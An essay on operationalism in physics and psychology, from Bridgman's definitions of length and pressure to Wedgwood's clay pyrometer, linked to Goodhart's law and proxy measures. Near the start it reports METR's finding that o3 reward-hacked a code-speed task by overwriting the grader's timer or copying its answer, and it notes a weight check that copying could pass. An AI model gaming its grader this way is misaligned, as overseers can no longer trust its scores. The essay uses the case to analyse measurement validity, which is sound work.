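# Operationalism in physics and psychology, and what it shows about defining values by measurements

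## Defining a concept by how it is measured

Operationalism is the view that a concept means nothing more than the procedure people use to measure it. The American physicist Percy Williams Bridgman stated it in 1927, with physics in mind. Psychologists took it up in the 1930s, and by the middle of the century most philosophers of science had turned against it. It raised the question of how far a measurement can stand in for the thing measured. That question has since become a practical one, because people who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often have to express what they want as a number for the system to increase.

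METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes one such case. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a piece of code run as fast as possible, and an automatic grader timed the result. METR found that in 6 of 24 runs, o3 got its score by overwriting the grader's timer or copying the grader's own answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means reaching a high score by a route that the score's designers did not intend.

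Whether those six runs failed depends on what "fast" means. If the word means only that the grader's timer returns a small number, the runs that overwrote the timer succeeded. Almost everyone will say that they failed, but that judgment relies on an idea of speed that is separate from the timer and that the timer ought to track. Bridgman's formula, taken literally, excludes such an idea.

### Bridgman's formula

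In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". The operations are physical acts of measuring for a physical concept, and mental steps, such as checking whether a series of magnitudes is continuous, for a mathematical one. He also required that each concept have a single set of operations, since using one name for two sets could cause ambiguity. He showed that length therefore splits into a separate concept for each way of measuring it.

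Bridgman (1882–1961) worked at Harvard and won the Nobel Prize in 1946 for his experiments at high pressure. He had a personal reason to worry about measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down at those pressures. He had to keep devising new measures as he beat his own records, and until he had a new one, nobody could say what pressure he had reached.

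Einstein's special theory of relativity gave Bridgman a second reason. Physicists had assumed that any two events either happen at the same time or do not. Einstein asked how anyone could tell when the events are far apart. He proposed sending a beam of light from each event to the midpoint between them and checking whether the beams arrive together. By this test, the answer depends on how the observer is moving. Bridgman thought earlier physicists had used "at the same time" in conditions where they had no way of applying it, and that they would have noticed the problem if they had paid a little attention to procedures.

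Bridgman argued for the new kind of definition by criticizing Newton's concept of absolute time. Newton had described absolute time by its properties, as something that flows evenly whatever else happens. Bridgman objected that nothing guarantees that nature contains a thing with those properties, and that the phrase "absolute time" has no meaning because every known way of measuring time is relative to something. He argued that a concept consisting of operations people really carry out cannot fail to fit experience in this way, and that physicists who kept to such concepts would never again face a revolution like Einstein's. This is a serious argument, but if a concept is defined as whatever an instrument shows, the definition can never be used to discover that the instrument is wrong.

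### A strong claim and a weak one

Writers use the word "operationalism" for both a strong claim and a weak one. The strong claim is that the procedure for applying or measuring a concept is the concept's meaning. On this view, an operational definition, which states that procedure, replaces whatever people understood by the word before. The weak claim is that researchers should say which procedure they are using, so that others can repeat the work and know what the numbers refer to. On the weak claim, an operational definition gives an indicator of the concept and does not change the rest of its meaning.

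Psychologists treated the two claims as one early on. Koch (1993), a severe critic of his own discipline, accused them of reading Bridgman through one slogan taken out of context. The accusation is only half fair. The slogan is hardly milder in context, since Bridgman makes the same claim about length in the sentence before it, in nearly the same words. But a few pages later he also wrote that we find a term's true meaning by watching "what a man does with it", and people do much more with the word "length" than measure.

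In 1938 Bridgman conceded that the formula was "obviously going too far when taken out of context", and in 1953 he told a symposium on operationalism that he had created a Frankenstein. B. F. Skinner, the leading behaviourist of his time, wrote that the formula "cannot be taken literally", in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28*, though he also complained that nobody had replaced it with an equally explicit statement. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, describes operationalism as "now widely rejected", but that rejection applies to the formula taken literally.

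The weak claim remains defensible. The philosopher Uljana Feest, whose work on the history of psychology the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, holds that psychologists who offered operational definitions were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage" of a concept. They were stating which observations they would count as signs of the thing for the time being, and they could change their minds as experimental results came in.

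A fever shows why the difference matters. Suppose a parent presses a plastic strip to a child's forehead and reads 36.8 °C. The child is flushed and shivering, and a thermometer under the tongue shows 39 °C. The parent will conclude that the strip is wrong. Someone who holds the weak claim can agree, adding only that the parent should label the first reading "forehead strip" and the second "mouth".

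Someone who holds the strong claim, and has defined the child's temperature as what the strip shows, cannot agree that the strip, correctly applied, gave a false reading. For him, the thermometer under the tongue measures a different quantity with the same name, so the two readings do not contradict each other. He can still say that the parent held the strip the wrong way up, because then the parent did not carry out the procedure. He can also say that the strip is useless for deciding whether to call a doctor, and propose defining temperature by the mouth thermometer from now on. But if he justifies the new definition by saying that the mouth thermometer comes nearer to how hot the child really is, he has given up the strong claim.

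The philosopher Donald Gillies made the point in general form in 1972. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, if the method of measurement defines the concept, the method is valid by convention and asking whether it is a good one is pointless. The question becomes interesting only when the concept has some meaning beyond the method. For the fever, that meaning comes from the shivering, the flush, the course of the illness over the next day and the fact that hot things warm the things they touch. If a reading fits none of these, that is evidence against the strip.

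Social scientists make the same point in their theory of measurement. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on tests that probe AI systems for harmful behaviour, defines validity as the extent to which a procedure measures what it purports to measure. It argues that using the same procedure twice is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison, whereas on the strong claim it would be both. It is not sufficient because the strip, pressed to the forehead of a child who has just come in from the snow and then to that of a child who has been sitting by the fire, gives two readings that nobody should compare. It is not necessary because two clinics with different but well-made thermometers can compare their patients' temperatures.

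### Proxy, target and Goodhart's law

The target (V in formulas) is what someone wants to know or bring about, and the proxy (U) is a measurable stand-in for it. The strong claim amounts to setting U equal to V by definition, so no gap between them is possible. Under the weak claim, the gap may be large or small, and finding out which requires investigation.

A task that BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, used in a reproduction of METR's work illustrates both terms. A model had to speed up a script that trains another model. The score was the logarithm of the script's running time in seconds, with lower scores being better. A solution counted only if the weights it produced, the numbers that make up the trained model, differed from those of a reference model by less than 5.3 in total. The target was training that is really faster and gives essentially the same result. The proxy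 was the running time together with the limit on the weights, which was there to stop a model from skipping the work. But the limit is itself a proxy for having done the training, and a script that copies the reference weights without training meets it perfectly and runs very quickly.

Goodhart's law says that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people or machines work to raise the proxy. It is named after Goodhart, a Bank of England economist who quipped in *Problems of monetary management* (1975) that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes". Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, turned this into a rule about measures that become targets. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), writing on the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'*, gave it the form most people now quote: "When a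 measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the number that people have orders to hit, which in the vocabulary of U and V is the proxy, not the target.

*Goodhart's law* (2018) reprints Goodhart's recollection of the evidence behind the quip. In the early 1970s, central banks began to use monetary aggregates, which are measures of the total money in an economy, to guide their efforts to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the aggregate that had had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates that central banks had picked. The usual explanation, which McIntyre (2000) quotes from an encyclopaedia, is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset. If the authorities restrict one kind of deposit, banks offer a similar kind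 that the official definition leaves out. People then have as much to spend as before, but the official figure no longer shows it.

This episode gives only limited support to Goodhart's law. Goodhart called his remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and the years in question included an oil shock and a sharp rise in inflation, which would have disturbed any statistical relationship. Chance may also have played a part. When someone picks the most stable-looking of several noisy relationships, its apparent stability is probably partly luck, so it is likely to become less stable even if nobody games the measure. But that would only bring the chosen aggregates back to the level of the others, and Goodhart's impression was that they did worse, so pressure on the measure probably did some of the damage. The law is best read as a tendency with a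 known mechanism, whose size in any given case is uncertain. Researchers have since put it into mathematical form for reward models, which learn from human judgements to give a score that another AI system is then optimized to raise.

### Four questions

Asking four questions reveals where a measurement may differ from what it is meant to measure, whether in a physics laboratory, a school or a training run.

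1. What procedure defines the concept?
2. What does a second procedure show in the overlap, the range of conditions in which both can be used?
3. What happens outside the range in which people have tried the procedure?
4. What happens when someone works to raise the reading?

Applying the weak claim means asking what procedure measures a concept, and the answer is often less definite than it looks. "Body temperature" names no procedure until someone specifies the instrument, the part of the body and perhaps the time of day. An abstract quality also has to be defined before anyone chooses a procedure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), a critique of the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, points out that these tests measure abstract qualities indirectly, unlike rulers and scales. It recommends that researchers first turn a loose background concept into an explicit, systematic one,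 and only then design an instrument and check it against that concept. It says computer scientists have mostly skipped the first step.

The main evidence that two procedures measure one thing is that their results agree where both can be used. Bridgman was willing to let two procedures share a name if their results agreed within experimental error wherever both could be applied, but he regarded this as a convenience and still thought they defined two concepts. His caution has some basis, since two unrelated quantities can agree by accident over a short range. When the procedures disagree, the strong claim leads to fragmentation, in which one concept splits into as many concepts as there are ways of measuring it. Under the weak claim, researchers would instead ask which procedure is at fault.

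Bridgman wrote that concepts are "undefined and meaningless" beyond the range already tried, and that anyone who makes statements about such a region is extrapolating by convention and must wait for later experiments to justify it. The danger remains even if "meaningless" is too strong. If testers have checked a score only against honest attempts at a task, then applying it to a new kind of attempt, such as code that rewrites the timer, is like using Bridgman's gauges beyond their tried range. The score's failure is less obvious than a broken gauge's, because the score still returns a number.

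The question of who is working to raise a reading hardly arises in physics, because steel in a press gains nothing from a high reading, whereas a bank, a pupil or a university does. Strathern's example was the British degree class known as a 2.1. The more that examiners and employers expect it of everyone, the less they can learn from it about any one student. The question also applies to the people who chose the measure. *Goodhart's law* adds that authorities who set a target often want to show that their policy has worked, and may overlook manipulation they have noticed so that they can claim success.

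## Length, with one concept for each way of measuring it

Bridgman had been extending the concept of pressure to higher ranges in his laboratory for almost twenty years before he wrote about extending concepts in this way. When he started, the highest pressure anyone could reach was about 3,000 kilograms per square centimetre, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* (1946). One kilogram per square centimetre is roughly atmospheric pressure. Kemble and Birch (1970), in *Percy Williams Bridgman*, think that he first wanted a reliable pressure scale rather than a record high pressure. For that he used a free-piston gauge, in which the fluid pushes up on a piston of known area and the experimenter adds weights until the piston balances. The pressure is the weight divided by the area.

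Bridgman could not build this gauge into a leak-free system, so he also used a coil of manganin, an alloy whose electrical resistance rises with pressure. The coil had to be calibrated against a piston gauge before its resistance could be converted into a pressure. Lisell had earlier found that the resistance rose linearly with pressure up to 4,200 atmospheres, and in 1911 Bridgman showed that it did so to at least 12,000 kilograms per square centimetre. His piston gauge stopped at 13,000, but he had already reported pressures of around 20,000. Coil readings at those pressures relied on the assumption that the resistance kept rising linearly, which no piston gauge could check.

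People had also applied the concept of simultaneity beyond the cases its procedure covered. An observer can tell by looking whether two events happen together if they are in the same place, but not if they are far apart, because the light from each takes time to arrive. Einstein's train example shows how his midpoint test can give different answers to two observers in relative motion.

Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a moving train and leaves scorch marks on the train and on the track. A man standing halfway between the marks on the track sees both flashes arrive together, so by the midpoint test the strikes were simultaneous. A woman sitting in the middle of the train is halfway between the marks on the train, but the train carries her towards the front flash and away from the rear one, so the front flash reaches her first. Light travels at the same speed in both directions for her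 too, and it had equal distances to cover, so she has to conclude that lightning struck the front first. Both have done the test correctly, and neither result is more valid than the other.

Bridgman was right that attention to procedures would have shown physicists that an observer has to do something to judge two events simultaneous, but that does not settle whether the observer's motion matters. If light had moved at a fixed speed through some medium, as most nineteenth-century physicists believed, the woman could have corrected for her own speed through it and agreed with the man. Physicists needed evidence about light to rule that out. *Operationism again*, a reply to the psychologist R. C. Grace, holds that Bridgman misdiagnosed the difficulties science faced in the 1920s. That seems too harsh in the case of simultaneity, because physicists had been using the word without a procedure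 for applying it, although a procedure alone would not have given them relativity.

### From a house to an electron

Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house, someone lays a rod against the wall, marks where the far end falls, moves the rod to start at the mark, and counts how many times it fits. The rod must not be a magnet, and it has to be at its standard temperature, or someone has to correct for the difference. Gravity also distorts a rod held upright. Bridgman thought a full description should even cover the rod's path and acceleration between placements, and he left them out only because experience had shown that varying them makes no difference. By his rule, a second set of operations introduces a second concept, which in principle needs its own name.

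He then considered measuring a moving street car. One can climb aboard with the rod and measure as before, and he thought it makes no difference whether one jumps on from behind or is picked up from the front. But nobody can climb aboard a star or a particle in a cathode-ray tube, so Einstein's procedure for these cases keeps the measurers on the ground. They set out synchronised clocks with an observer at each. The two observers who find the ends of the car beside them at an agreed time then measure the distance between their own positions with an ordinary rod. This method requires locating both ends at the same time. Observers in relative motion disagree about which events happen at the same time, so they also disagree about the length.

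The relation between the two results is L = L₀√(1 − v²/c²), where L₀ is the length measured on board, L the length measured from the ground, v the speed of the car and c the speed of light. For a ten-metre car moving at ten metres per second, the difference is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, a few times the width of a proton. At six-tenths of the speed of light, observers on the ground would get eight metres while the passengers still got ten. Bridgman held that these had been two concepts all along, which coincide when the car is at rest.

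Large distances need other procedures. A surveyor measures one base line with a tape and calculates the other distances from the angles between lines of sight. This replaces a length found by touch with one found by light, and it assumes that light travels in straight lines and that Euclid's geometry holds for them. The mathematician Gauss measured the angles of one large triangle on the Earth's surface and found that they added up to 180 degrees, within his measurement error. Later experiments by the physicist Michelson showed that more accurate measurements would have given slightly more or less than 180 degrees, depending on whether the light went round the triangle with or against the Earth's rotation. Bridgman thought it impracticable to check the sides of a triangle that size with a metre stick.

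The distance to the Moon can't be measured with a rod. Astronomers in 1927 sighted the Moon from opposite ends of the Earth's diameter, measured two angles of the triangle and used Euclidean geometry to work out the third. (Observatories now time laser pulses to and from reflectors that astronauts left there, which is still a measurement by light.) For the nearer stars, astronomers used parallax, the small shift in a star's apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. For more distant stars, they used a link between brightness and spectrum that they had found in stars near enough for parallax. Bridgman doubted that anyone knew any astronomical distance beyond the Moon's to better than 0.1 per cent. He wrote that saying a star is 100,000 light years away was "an entire different kind of thing" from saying that a goal post is 100 metres away.

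Measuring by touch also fails at very small lengths. An engineer can stack steel gauge blocks to measure a short length, but as the lengths shrink he has to remove first the dirt between the blocks, then the film of moisture, then the film of gas. Eventually he reaches the atoms of the blocks themselves, which have no sharp edges. So when a physicist says that the layers of atoms in a crystal are 3 × 10⁻⁸ centimetres apart, he has calculated the distance by putting X-ray data into an equation from the wave theory of light, not by stacking layers until they made a centimetre. Bridgman accepted this number because other measurements could contradict it. The spacing and the density of the crystal give the weight of its atoms, and those weights correctly predict the densities of other crystals.

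The electron's diameter had no such support. Textbooks gave it as about 10⁻¹³ centimetres, a figure calculated from the equations of electromagnetism. Nobody knew whether those equations held at such a small scale, and testing them would have required measuring lengths at that scale, which could only be done by using the equations. Bridgman called this a vicious circle. He was right to doubt the figure, since later experiments that probed at least a hundred times more finely have found no sign that the electron has a diameter.

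Bridgman conceded that different procedures may share a name if they give the same results wherever both can be used. But he warned that better instruments might one day reveal a difference between them, as they had for light going round a triangle, and he wanted physicists to remember where the "joints" in their concepts were.

### A ruler and a thermometer that both read 37

The philosopher L. J. Russell, reviewing the book in 1928, asked why agreement between measurements should matter to someone who believes in separate concepts. According to *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992), a history of operationalism in psychology, Russell argued that if the rod and the surveyor's triangle measure different things, getting the same number from both is no more significant than a ruler on someone's chest and a thermometer in his mouth both reading 37. By the same reasoning, nobody should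 feel uneasy when the rod and the triangle give quite different numbers.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the ruler and the thermometer give the same number just once, by a lucky choice of units. In Fahrenheit the thermometer reads 98.6. Measurements by rod and by triangulation agree on field after field, in any unit, so long as both use the same one. A defender of Bridgman can call this agreement a law connecting two quantities, and physics does contain such laws. For example, the mass that makes a body hard to push and the mass that makes it heavy have matched in every test, to better than one part in a trillion. Physicists found this remarkable until Einstein's general theory of relativity explained it.

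But physicists distinguish those two masses because they have different roles in the theory, not because a balance and a spring are different instruments. There is a plainer explanation for why the rod and the triangle agree. The posts are some distance apart, and both methods measure that distance, because a rod changes little when moved and light travels in nearly straight lines. The strong claim rules out this explanation, because it implies that there is no distance apart from the methods.

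Russell's argument also applies to two rulers, to two people with one ruler, and to one person who uses it on Monday and again on Tuesday. Bridgman ignored the path of the rod between placements because changing it does not change the result, and he could ignore the day of the week for the same reason. That is sensible, but it is an equally good reason to treat length by tape and length by triangulation as one concept wherever they agree, which he refused to do. In the case of two people, he moved towards the absurd conclusion in Russell's argument. In a talk at Harvard in 1939 he insisted that science is private, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he would not regard another person's account of an operation as the same kind of thing as an operation he had carried out himself.

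Physicists also speak of better and worse procedures. Schlesinger (1967), in *Operationalism*, credits Russell with the point that one procedure can be called better than another only in relation to something beyond the procedures themselves. Green gives the example of an electronic watch, which most people would say keeps better time than one with a spring. Agreement with other clocks of the same kind can't be what makes a clock better, since identical clocks that all run slow in the cold will still agree with each other.

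Bridgman had a stronger reply available, which was to judge procedures by how simple they make the physics, as he did for velocity. A driver could divide the distance he travels, measured by milestones, by the time on his dashboard clock instead of the time on clocks beside the road. At ordinary speeds the two velocities are indistinguishable. As the car approaches the speed of light, the dashboard clock runs ever slower as seen from the road, so the driver's figure grows without limit, and on this definition light itself has infinite velocity. Bridgman found it natural that a body's speed would then have no upper limit, but most unnatural that light would have infinite velocity. He concluded that no definition makes everything simple at once. Choosing between definitions in this way does not require assuming that there is a true velocity.

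Simplicity does not explain mistakes so well, and Bridgman's own work contains one. He calibrated his gauges using the pressure at which mercury melts at 0 °C, which his observations of 1911 put at 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre. All the compressibilities he measured with the manganin gauge depended on that figure. Kemble and Birch report that workers in the 1960s, with much more elaborate apparatus, got 7,715.6, and they say Bridgman's figure was in error by perhaps 1 per cent. Nobody had redefined pressure in the meantime. A defender of operationalism can say that both groups were attempting the same operation, force divided by area, and that the later one carried it out more exactly. But then the operation is an ideal that no apparatus quite achieves, whereas Bridgman said a physical concept consists of actual physical acts. Physicists judge how close they have come to that ideal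 by using what they know about other things, such as how steel gives way under load.

### The cost of many lengths

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that Bridgman's rule would multiply concepts of length and temperature without end and make them "practically unmanageable" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The physicist R. B. Lindsay had complained in 1937 that the rule would defeat the aim of physics, which is to describe experience with as few concepts as possible.

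Hempel compared science to a net in which the concepts are knots and the laws are the threads between them. As scientists discover laws, they often have to revise the procedures they began with. Suppose an object's length is defined as the number of times a particular steel rod fits along it. Then the rod cannot grow longer when it warms up, since it always fits along itself once, and the house must get shorter on a warm day. Physicists preferred to say that steel expands, and they changed the procedure to require a standard temperature for the rod. Bridgman included this precaution in his procedure for measuring a house. If every such revision produced a new concept, no procedure could be a better way of measuring length than an earlier one.

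One might avoid having a separate concept of length for each procedure by letting one procedure define length and treating the others as indirect ways of finding it. Schlesinger considers calculating a body's length from its swing as a pendulum. A uniform rod hung by one end swings with a period of 2π√(2L/3g), where L is its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, so a one-metre rod takes about 1.64 seconds. On this proposal, measuring with a rod defines length, and the pendulum calculation uses an equation containing that already defined quantity. Schlesinger thinks this distinction is much harder to maintain for temperature, because a mercury thermometer has no better claim to define temperature than a platinum wire.

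Since 1983 the metre has been defined as the distance light travels in 1/299,792,458 of a second, which makes timing light the defining procedure and laying down rods an indirect one. Metrologists chose that fraction so that the new metre would match the old one within experimental error, as Bridgman required for keeping the same name. On the strong claim that each way of measuring defines its own concept, "length" nevertheless came to mean a different quantity that year, even though the change made no practical difference to builders.

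Bridgman answered the charge of fragmentation by arguing that unity has to be shown, not assumed. Two methods that agree over some range may be measuring the same thing, but we need a reason to think so. Hempel's point that science aims at a unified account does not refute this, because having that aim is no evidence that nature can be described that way. Bridgman doubted that it could, and wrote in 1929 that if we extend our range far enough, we shall find nature "neither understandable nor subject to law".

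Cosmologists have done what Bridgman's rule required. They calculate a galaxy's "luminosity distance" from how bright it looks and its "angular diameter distance" from how large it looks. In a room, the two are the same. For a galaxy whose light has stretched to twice its original wavelength on the way here, the luminosity distance is four times the angular diameter distance. Cosmologists can work with both concepts because the theory of an expanding universe gives the exact relation between them. Hempel therefore overestimated the harm in having several concepts, but he was right that laws connect them. The law in this case came from general relativity, which Bridgman accused of having lost touch with operations.

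### Pencils, equations and Einstein's reply

Henry Margenau, a physicist at Yale, asked at a symposium in 1953 what an operation is. If only work with instruments counts, the requirement to define concepts by operations is too strict, because even measuring a house involves counting, which is mental, and finding the spacing between layers of atoms in a crystal requires solving an equation. If thinking and calculating also count, the requirement excludes almost nothing. Drawing up an astrological chart, for example, is a set of operations on paper that anyone can learn and repeat.

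Bridgman had allowed mental operations for mathematical concepts from the beginning, and in 1938 he complained that the most widespread misconception about his method was that it recognised only laboratory work. *Operational Analysis and the Nature of Some Physical Concepts*, a report of a discussion of his views, records his belief that physicists can draw no sharp line between instrumental and mental operations. In his later writings he accepted "paper and pencil operations" as long as they connect, at least indirectly, with instruments. This condition does not exclude astrology, which starts from the measured positions of the planets. Schlesinger reports that critics called this form of operationalism a platitude, since nobody would have accepted a theory whose concepts had no bearing on anything observable. Bridgman still preferred instrumental operations but gave no convincing reason,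 and at the 1953 symposium he admitted that he had never worked out what makes an operation suitable.

Bridgman's own examples point to a better requirement, that there be a second, independent way to determine a quantity. The electron's diameter and the crystal spacing were both calculated, but the spacing could conflict with a measured density, whereas nothing independent could conflict with the diameter. This requirement leaves room for theory and still excludes some quantities. Bridgman came close to it in 1927, when he proposed a test for whether a quantity that nobody observes directly is real. But it assumes that two procedures can bear on the same quantity, which the strong claim does not allow.

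Bridgman's dispute with Einstein was about theories as a whole. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman doubted whether the curvature of space-time, the central idea of general relativity, was close enough to physical experience to serve as an ultimate explanation. In a 1949 volume of essays on Einstein, he accused Einstein of carrying into the general theory the same uncritical attitude that the special theory had exposed. Einstein replied briefly in *Einstein's Reply to Criticisms* (1949) that a system can qualify as a physical theory even if not all of its assertions can be separately interpreted and operationally tested.

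Einstein had the stronger argument. Nobody reads the curvature of space-time directly off an instrument, but general relativity, which includes it, predicts that the weaker gravity at a navigation satellite's height will make its clock gain about 45 microseconds a day, and engineers have to allow for that. Bridgman in effect conceded. He already accepted that physicists could use quantum mechanics' wave function, which connects with experiments only indirectly, and in 1953 he said that operational thinking need not place "the slightest restriction" on what theorists construct. Lindsay remarked that this was Einstein's position.

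### Bridgman's second thoughts

In a 1938 paper Bridgman granted that his formula went too far, and he was still qualifying it in 1953. In the same paper he proposed that to know what he means by a term, one must know the conditions under which he would use it. Measuring is only one of those conditions. On this account a carpenter with a tape and a surveyor with a theodolite can mean the same thing by "length", so the rule of one concept for each procedure no longer follows. He never withdrew his advice to keep track of where the procedure changes, which does not depend on that rule.

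At the 1953 symposium Bridgman said that, listening to the other speakers, he felt he had "only a historical connection" with operationalism. He said he had created a Frankenstein that had got away from him, and that he abhorred the word "operationalism" because it suggested a dogma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now claimed only that it is better to analyse science into things people do than into objects. His complaint is understandable when applied to the psychologists. Many of them, including several who took part in their own symposium in 1945, valued operations because they were public, whereas Bridgman thought they were as private as a toothache. The complaint is less fair to the philosophers, who had attacked a doctrine about meaning that he had published.

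In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman hoped that physicists who kept track of where their concepts switched from one way of measuring to another would have no need of "the unborn Einsteins". In 1959 he found it incomprehensible that he had ever expected to "eliminate the possibility of a bright new idea against which I would be defenseless".

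## Temperature above the range of the thermometer

The English potter Josiah Wedgwood (1730–1795) faced Bridgman's problem more than a century earlier, with temperature instead of pressure. Mercury boils at about 356 °C and kilns reach around 1,000 °C, so mercury thermometers could not measure firing temperatures. According to the V&A's *Pyrometer*, a museum record of one of Wedgwood's instruments, ceramics factories relied on skilled workers' estimates, with inconsistent results.

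Wedgwood, in *An Attempt to Make a Thermometer for Measuring the Higher Degrees* (1782), complained that "red", "bright red" and "white" heat each covered too wide a range. In his own experiments, he had recorded heat by the piece's position in the kiln. But pieces from the top sometimes came out no hotter than pieces from the middle, and the record was useless to anyone with a different kiln.

### A thermometer made of clay

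Clay shrinks in a hot fire and stays shrunk, so a potter can measure the shrinkage after it cools. Wedgwood cut pieces of Cornish porcelain clay exactly half an inch wide. His gauge was a pair of straight brass rules, two feet long, set half an inch apart at one end and three-tenths of an inch apart at the other, with 240 divisions along them. An unfired piece fitted only at the wide end, while a fired one slid along until the gap became too narrow. Each division marked a shrinkage of 1/600 of the piece's original width.

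Wedgwood set the zero of his clay pyrometer at a red heat fully visible in daylight, roughly where the clay begins to shrink. On this scale silver melted at 28 degrees, gold at 32 and cast iron at 130. The hottest fire he could make, in a small air furnace, reached 160.

The scale was useful at once. Wedgwood found that one glassworks melted flint glass at 114 degrees and another at 70, a difference he thought the workmen might not know about. He also refired scraps of Roman and Etruscan pottery until they began to shrink again, and concluded that the original fires had reached between 20 and 32 degrees. He needed no other thermometer for this work, only the same clay every time, and he offered the Royal Society part of a clay bed that he said would supply the world "for numerous ages".

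On the strong claim, this work was complete and honest, because it had one procedure, one concept and a name of its own. But two years later, in *An Attempt to Compare and Connect the Thermometer for Strong Fire* (1784), Wedgwood regretted that his scale stood "in a detached state" and set out to join it to Fahrenheit's, so that people could express every degree of heat "in one language".

### Through silver to 21,877°F

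He used silver to link the two scales, because it expands steadily at temperatures a mercury thermometer can check and stays solid at a low red heat. He slid a piece of silver along a second tapering gauge made of baked clay. Heating it from 50°F to the boiling point of water, 212°F, moved it 8 divisions. At the boiling point of mercury, which he took to be 600°F, it had moved 27½ divisions from its starting point. In both cases, one division corresponded to about 20°F.

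Then he put the silver gauge and some clay pieces together in a large enamelling oven and read both at two red heats. When the clay showed 2¼ degrees, the silver had moved 66 divisions, which made 50 + 66 × 20 = 1,370°F. When the clay showed 6¼, the silver had moved 92 divisions, which made 1,890°F. Four clay degrees were therefore worth 520°F, or 130°F each, and the conversion was

F = 1,077½ + 130W,

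where W is the reading in Wedgwood's degrees. For the air furnace, at W = 160, this gives 21,877°F, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface.

Wedgwood had assumed that silver keeps expanding at the same rate above 600°F and that clay shrinks evenly as it heats. He had compared the two over only four of his degrees, then extrapolated nearly forty times as far. Both assumptions were wrong. Silver melts at 1,763°F, so his solid piece of silver cannot have been at 1,890°F. When later chemists compared pieces from an old Wedgwood gauge with a gas thermometer, the clay gave readings of 4 at 800 °C, 36 at 1,200 °C and 132 at 1,550 °C. One of his degrees equaled about 50 °C near the bottom of the scale and less than 4 °C near the top. By those figures, his air furnace was at roughly 3,000°F.

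### Daniell's objection

The chemist Andrea Sella writes in *Taming the fiery heat of kiln and furnace* that doubts emerged only after Wedgwood's death. One of the sharpest critics was the chemist John Frederic Daniell, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He wrote that everyone who worked with silver crucibles knew from unhappy experience how soon silver melts after it turns bright red. Wedgwood's table put red heat at 1,077°F and melting silver at 4,717°F. Daniell called this "4 1/2 times higher" and argued that neither the extra fuel nor the extra draught of air needed to melt the silver could justify such a gap. He also noticed that the table put the melting point of cast iron some 5,000 degrees above the welding heat of iron, 12,777°F, although welding is itself the beginning of melting.

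The multiple of 4½ means little, because the zero of Fahrenheit's scale is arbitrary, but the gap of 3,640°F is enough for his purpose. It is more than three times the rise from a cold room to red heat, and a silversmith who had to heat his crucible through it would have noticed the extra fuel it took.

Daniell did have a better thermometer, a pyrometer he had described in print in 1821, which measured high temperatures by the expansion of platinum. But his argument from fuel and draught is stronger because it does not depend on this instrument, since anyone who doubted silver could doubt platinum too. *On the Measurement of High Temperatures*, a paper of the same decade, credited Daniell's instrument with clearing up many anomalies but objected that platinum expands less than any other metal.

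The French chemist Guyton de Morveau had also tried platinum. He compared it with the clay only up to the melting point of antimony, and on that basis cut the value of a Wedgwood degree from 130°F to 62½°F. This moved the zero of the clay scale down to 517°F. Daniell, in *On a New Register-Pyrometer, for Measuring the Expansions of Solids* (1830), pointed out that Wedgwood had described the zero as a red heat visible in daylight, yet Guyton's table placed the melting point of lead and the boiling point of mercury above it. Lead does not glow visibly in daylight at its melting point, so the table was wrong.

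Two other French chemists, Clément and Desormes, calculated the temperature of hot metal from the ice it melted or the water it warmed. They estimated that cast iron melts at 3,164°F. Daniell, who did not know of their work at the time, had got 3,479°F using platinum, and Wedgwood's figure was 17,977°F.

The agreement between Daniell and the French chemists was more than enough to rule out Wedgwood's figure, but it did not make their own figures right. Cast iron melts at about 2,100 to 2,200°F, so both were around a thousand degrees too high. The likely reason is that at high temperatures platinum expands more per degree and iron gives up more heat per degree, so assuming a constant rate leads to an overestimate with either method.

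### Operations that are not measurements

The philosopher Hasok Chang, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on operationalism, asks why everyone, Wedgwood included, wanted the clay scale translated into Fahrenheit when it already met every practical need. His answer is that people already had ways of heating and cooling objects that connected the temperatures in a kiln with everyday ones. They could bring a pot to white heat by leaving it longer on the same kind of fire that warms soup, and cool it again by leaving it in cold air. A smith can melt iron without knowing precisely how hot it is. These physical operations use instruments but are not measurements, and they gave "temperature" a meaning inside the kiln before anyone could measure it reliably there.

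Bridgman asked for a reason to think that procedures that agree where their ranges overlap measure the same thing. Lindsay and Gillies held that only a theory could provide one. Chang thinks that ordinary handling of the objects is sometimes enough.

Against the strong claim he is plainly right, because on that view Daniell would have had nothing to object to. The distance between Chang and the critics who call for theory is smaller than it looks, though. Daniell was assuming that more fuel gives more heat and that temperature rises roughly in step with the heat supplied. Chang describes these as very basic assumptions about causes, which they are, but they can still fail. Once silver starts to melt it stays at 1,763°F until the last of it is liquid, however much charcoal the smith adds. (Chang makes an exception for changes of state.)

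Such assumptions also yield only rough limits. They ruled out 4,717°F as the melting point of silver, but they could not have decided between 1,892°F, which follows from Guyton's correction, and about 1,650°F, which Daniell got by valuing a Wedgwood degree at 20°F. The true melting point lies between these two figures.

### Bridgman's test of what is real

Bridgman himself allowed more than one operation for a single quantity, in a passage of *The Logic of Modern Physics* that few of his critics noticed. The passage is about constructs, quantities that physicists invent to deal with things nobody can observe directly.

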